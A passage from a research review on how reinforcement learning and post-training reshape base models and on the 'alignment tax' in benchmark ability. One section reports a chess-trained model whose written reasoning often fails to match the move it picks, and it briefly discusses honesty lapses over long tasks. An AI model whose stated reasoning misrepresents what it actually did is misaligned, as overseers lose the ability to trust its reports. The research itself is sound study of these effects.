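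Reinforcement learning still seems to remove solutions more often than it adds them. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a range of trained models with their starting points and found that more questions had a verified solution only before training than only after it.

### One format crowds out the others

All these studies used base models whose pretraining data is largely secret, so nobody could trace a solution to its source. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of math text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM's solutions are short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2's are ordinary prose.

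The researchers then trained the models on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers. A small model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within one pass through the problems, and made its largest gain in accuracy at the same time. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

Models didn't always settle on their most common or most accurate format. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model started with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though TinyGSM's was still more accurate. The model's overall accuracy dropped. The 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, which had been its rarest format and wasn't its most accurate. Choosing the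 base model's most common format would have predicted the result correctly for only one of these three models.

A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the small model kept writing some solutions in prose, its pass@64 held steady, and it was about as accurate on a single attempt. But Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave a much lower pass@128 than no penalty. That penalty may have been too weak to preserve variety.

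Reinforcement learning did more than select an output format. After training only on grade-school problems, most of the larger models gained about 10 percentage points on a harder benchmark, with one rising from 33.4% to 43.8%. The models that gained most had seen similar problems in pretraining.

### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly amplifies abilities the base model already has, it might work even when the rewards are useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

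| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, where Qwen's math models learned to write out Python code as they reason, without running it. Random rewards raised the share of solutions containing such code from 65% to over 90%.

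They attribute the amplification to clipping, the rule in GRPO that ignores further changes to a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 90% reaches the lower limit at 72%, but it can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. Random updates therefore tend to favor what the model already does.

Other researchers doubt this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, presents two alternatives and considers the question open. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that random rewards switch the model to recalling stored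 answers. The second alternative is that strong models of any family improve in this way, since clipping has too small an effect to matter.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Shao and colleagues left out the standard instruction to put the answer in a box, and that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to such details. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the Shao study in a critique of papers whose starting scores were lower than those in official releases or standardized tests. A better prompt might therefore have produced some of the 21 points without any training. Either way, the points came from the base model, since the rewards contained nothing to learn.

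*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards as a measuring tool by applying them to successive checkpoints from one pretraining run. Early checkpoints barely improved with any reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, and by midtraining some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. A base model seems to acquire the components of a skill before it can use them unaided.

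### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary both stages at once. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them through SFT to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning fit a simple formula:

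$$R=f(L)+g\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*R* is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, *L* is the pretraining loss, *C* is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and *C*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount. The slope *g* is the gain in *R* from each tenfold increase in *C*.

Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and models that had seen more games in pretraining improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on math text followed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' warning that pretraining loss can be a misleading guide to coverage. But Shen and colleagues compared models with the same design trained on the same kind of data, and loss may be a much weaker guide when comparing base models from different developers.

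As Yue and colleagues would expect, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in all but the smallest model, and further pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did.

The effect on individual moves varied more. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT checkpoint already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move instead. Shen and colleagues call the raised moves "nearly absent" before training, but a move with a probability of 4% has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. The description fits whole solutions better, because a model would solve a puzzle that needs three 4% moves in a row only about once in 15,600 attempts.

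### Predicting the gain from the starting model

Qu's experiments study that gap between single steps and whole solutions. The tasks use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, modulo 10. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. A model must carry out two to four operations in order, and it earns a reward only if every step is right.

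The table shows results on 150 held-out problems before and after identical reinforcement learning, with the later figures averaged over three runs.

| Model | Supervised training beforehand | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
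| Qwen3 1.7B | F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | F and G separately | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |

On tasks where Qwen already solved most problems within 64 attempts, training mainly raised pass@1, as Yue and colleagues found. Training also sharply raised pass@64 on tasks where Qwen had solved few problems. Qu argues that the two sides of the debate have studied models that differed in what they could already do, and that it is more useful to ask what a given model can already do on a given task.

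Gemma is the exception. It had solved none of the held-out problems in 64 attempts each, so Qu's measure predicted no improvement. But it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those rare successes were evidently enough for it to learn a procedure that worked on problems it had never solved. By Yue and colleagues' standard this is a new ability, although it developed from a few correct solutions that the model already produced. To predict the gain, a developer should therefore sample the model on the training problems as well as the test problems.

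Testing the component skills separately was less helpful. Some models failed almost every isolated test of G but used it correctly inside longer solutions. Qu doesn't claim that these tests improve on counting full solutions.

### From reasoning to values and manner

A base model may need thousands of attempts to produce one correct proof, but it can easily argue either side of most moral and political questions, so its limits on reasoning don't apply directly to values. Even if reinforcement learning could only amplify what a base model already does, it could still move the model toward many different stances, as in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on abortion.

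Good conduct over a long task may be more like a proof. If a model has a 95% chance of acting honestly at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without a lapse only 0.6% of the time. If training rewarded only flawless runs, the model would rarely earn a reward, and the starting model's habits would matter more. Rewarding individual steps would help, as partial credit did in Clay and colleagues' toy task.

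Pass@k also has a different meaning outside mathematics. Someone who can check answers can sample 256 and keep a correct one, but a person who receives a dishonest answer has no other samples to choose from. For harmful behavior, the same formula measures risk. If a model gives a harmful response in an average of one in 1,000 conversations, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in the next 1,000.

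Zhao and colleagues' results are probably the most relevant to an assistant's style. Their reward did not depend on a solution's format, but training still eliminated most formats and even made a model more consistent in its choice of quotation marks. Preference data does reward some aspects of style, such as tone and length. In aspects it neither rewards nor penalizes, an assistant may still end up with one narrow style, which depends on the pretraining mixture in ways that are hard to predict.

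Rewarding right answers also may not measure whether the stated reasoning is honest. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model different SFT data before reinforcement learning on chess. Training it to directly name the best move led to the strongest play, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of moves led to comparable play and reasoning that did match. The SFT checkpoint therefore determined how well the reasoning matched the move, a difference barely reflected in the final score.

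The random-reward experiments suggest repeating preference-training runs with shuffled labels as a control, on at least two families of base model. If an assistant still becomes more polite or more cautious, the raters' preferences can't be the reason.

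## The alignment tax: what post-training costs relative to the starting model

Reinforcement learning on math problems often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Training a model to be helpful and safe can have costs too. Researchers call such a cost an alignment tax, meaning the performance a model loses, relative to its starting point, when developers align it:

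$$\text{tax}=\Phi(\text{starting model})-\Phi(\text{aligned model})$$

Here Φ is a score on some test of ability. If the tax is negative, the model improved.

The formula does not specify which model is the starting point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model, so its tax covers all of post-training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with safety training for reasoning models, uses the reasoning model just before that training, so its tax covers only that stage. The taxes of successive stages add up to the total, so a loss in SFT can hide a later gain from reinforcement learning in the total.

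### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its post-trained versions on standard benchmarks. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
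|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On HellaSwag, the RLHF model scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the SFT model, so there is an alignment tax relative to GPT-3 but not relative to the SFT model. On DROP, SFT did not lower the score, but RLHF lowered it by 8 points. The SFT scores are only an approximate baseline for the effect of reinforcement learning, because the RLHF models started from a different SFT version, trained with some pretraining text mixed in.

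The measured loss also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the SFT model scored only 15.8. With examples, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task but needed the examples to show it what kind of answer to give.

### Repairing the losses with pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by continuing some ordinary pretraining during reinforcement learning. They added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting GPT-3's original training text:

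$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

They set γ at 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated in training, which doubled the training time. As the last column of the table shows, the performance losses disappeared on HellaSwag and SQuADv2 and shrank on the other two tests. Labelers liked the model's responses about as much as before.

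A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2, 100 times its usual value, and used GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover.

This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. Only 2.6% of the customers' prompts were questions about a supplied text, and few were in languages other than English. A model can stay close to the reference on the training prompts and still get worse at reading comprehension and translation. The KL penalty therefore preserves less of the reference model than one might expect from its formula.

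### Small models lose more

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had tested for an alignment tax a few months earlier, using a prompt instead of RLHF. The prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, it lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes, though changes in the test's formatting had a much larger effect.

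A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the small models can't have lost the ability to program. Their scores fell because the prompt interfered with their use of it. Some of the tax that researchers measure after training may likewise come from models failing to use abilities they still have. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive forms of alignment might reduce performance more.

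*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF. Small models' average accuracy fell across seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it did, which suggests that RLHF mainly helped them understand the questions. RLHF also improved large models' programming, but prompting the original programming model with a few examples worked slightly better.

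Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment takes almost no ability away from large models, but InstructGPT lost ability at 175 billion parameters. The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. InstructGPT lost most on reading comprehension and translation, and the seven tests Bai and colleagues used did not include SQuADv2, DROP or any translation. Bai and colleagues also note that their preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

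The measured alignment tax can depend heavily on the choice of test. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the same DPO training, repeated with eight random seeds, lowered a model's score by 0.6 points on one task, 3.5 on another and 30.2 on a third. The first loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The average loss, about 11 points, is not close to any of the three. Performance on the second task fell even though the training data included 171 related preference pairs, so having relevant data did not guarantee protection.

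### Averaging the weights before and after

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a way to reduce the tax after training, using little compute. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations to make an SFT checkpoint, then trained that checkpoint to produce responses that a reward model scored highly. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then fell.

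They then averaged the two models, weight by weight:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

The interpolated model is the SFT checkpoint at α = 0 and the RLHF model at α = 1. Plotting the reward and test score of models at values in between gives a curve that shows how much ability a developer can keep at each level of reward.

Averaging gave a better curve than nearly every alternative, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. It also beat a KL penalty in experiments with PPO. Mixing in pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because the sample was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

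The formula for the optimal policy helps to explain what averaging does. When two models' weights differ only a little, averaging the weights roughly averages their log-probabilities. If the RLHF model is at its optimum, the average is

$$(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\log\pi^*=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r}{\beta/\alpha}+\text{constant}$$

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/α. An equal mixture therefore resembles a model trained with twice the penalty. It may work better in practice because averaging moves the model back toward its starting point on every kind of text, while the penalty acts only on the training prompts.

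Averaging the weights of two separately pretrained networks would normally produce nonsense, because the same weight has a different function in each. Averaging the SFT and RLHF checkpoints works, which suggests that RLHF left most of the SFT checkpoint's internal organization in place.

The gains in reward and the losses in ability also seem to come partly from different changes to the weights. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, reward and test scores both improved. They then gave the early, middle and late layers separate mixing ratios, chosen to maximize reward. Applying this method to the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B produced small gains without any trade-off. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

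The method reduced the tax but didn't eliminate it. It also can't recover anything the model lost during SFT, because the average doesn't include the base model.

### Safety training in reasoning models

Reasoning models have an extra stage of training, which gives researchers another possible starting model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Other researchers had made that model by training Qwen 32B Instruct on worked reasoning. One version of the refusal data had the same few words of reasoning before every refusal, while the other had lengthy reasoning before each one. The table shows accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks and the rate of harmful answers to harmful questions (all in %).

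| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on reasoned refusals lowered the reasoning model's average score by 7 points, but it still scored almost 16 points higher than Qwen 32B Instruct. Training on short refusals left the model worse than either starting model. It may have learned to think briefly about everything, so it could still have much of its mathematical ability without using it. Measuring how long it reasoned about math problems would help test this.

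Two other reasoning models built on Qwen 32B Instruct gave different results. The first, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on reasoned refusals, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Another DeepSeek model had written those refusals, so they probably resembled the trained model's own reasoning. The second, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

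These experiments probably overstate how much reasoning ability a careful developer would lose, since the safety stage included no reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues note that, according to DeepSeek's report on R1, the model's final training stage combined safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists later attempts to reduce the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so brevity alone may not explain the damage from short refusals.

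### The sharpening tax

An aligned model can have a negative tax when given one attempt at a task and a positive tax when given many. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in agents, which use software tools to work through a task in several steps. Pretraining data contains few examples of such work, so base models might be expected to fail at it. The researchers compared 14 base models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks. They gave the base models simple instructions and accepted tool requests in a looser format.

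The post-trained models usually did better on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up with more attempts. The table shows how the largest Gemma model's results changed over 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, which asks an agent to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site.

| Result | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
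| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model completely reliable on a quarter of the tasks, but it also raised the share it never solved by almost 32 percentage points. The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts, whereas the smallest Gemma model's post-trained version was still ahead after 128. This reverses the pattern Bai and colleagues found, in which the alignment tax was largest for small models. Oh and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more from greater reliability because they have few rare solutions to lose.

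To summarize these curves, the researchers measure how much a model gains from retrying:

$$S(K)=\frac{\text{pass@}K-M(K)}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

Here *M*(*K*) is the average of the pass rates at 1 through *K* − 1 attempts. The sharpening tax is the base model's *S* minus the post-trained model's. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The sharpening tax can be positive even when a model has only improved. Suppose post-training raises the chance of solving each task from 10% to 50% per attempt. Both models would solve almost everything within 128 attempts, but *S* would fall from 0.079 to 0.016 because the post-trained model needs fewer retries, giving a tax of 0.063. The counts of tasks never solved are therefore better evidence that a model has lost the ability to solve some tasks.

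The comparison also favors the base models in some ways. Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning. They gave only the base models the special instructions and looser format, because the same setup made the post-trained models worse. The developers haven't published their full training recipes, so Oh and colleagues can't identify which stage caused the losses.

A smaller experiment isolates reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its success rate on one attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its success rate within 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then trained a version that chose its moves more randomly on puzzles it kept failing and less randomly on those it had mastered. This version reached 61.1% on one attempt and 69.7% within 128. Much of the loss therefore came from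 the training method and was avoidable.

These results show that some open-weight models released in 2026 still do worse than their base versions when both get many attempts. Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither company releases their base versions.

### Less varied responses

Much of the sharpening tax is a loss of variety, since a model that always tries the same approach gains nothing from retrying. This loss may not show up in accuracy. On FrozenLake, a navigation game, Oh and colleagues' two training methods reached the same validation success rate, but the wording of the model trained with ordinary PPO had become much more predictable.

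The sharpening tax can be measured only on tasks with a clear test of success, so it doesn't capture variety in stories or advice. Bai and colleagues had already found a narrowing in ordinary language, where their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the base models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. This narrowing may also be part of why Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predict human behavior less accurately.

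### Same ability, different behavior

A small alignment tax means that a model kept its abilities, but its behavior may still have changed a great deal. With pretraining text mixed into its post-training, the largest InstructGPT model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 69% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. Training on documents about aligned AIs greatly reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models but lowered their average scores on ability tests by only 2 to 4 points.

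Methods that reduce the tax can also bring back behavior that developers wanted to change. When the TruthfulQA prompt told the model to avoid myths and admit uncertainty, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers 59% of the time if trained without the pretraining text and 32% if trained with it, compared with 24% for GPT-3. The added text restored the model's reading comprehension but undid most of the improvement in truthfulness on this test.

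A model with a negative alignment tax can still behave much like its starting model. Bai and colleagues' large RLHF models did better than their base models on most tests of ability. But when the researchers reworded the test sentences about occupations so that all the models would use gendered words, the RLHF models' gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the base models. The largest RLHF models behaved much like a base model sampled with less randomness.
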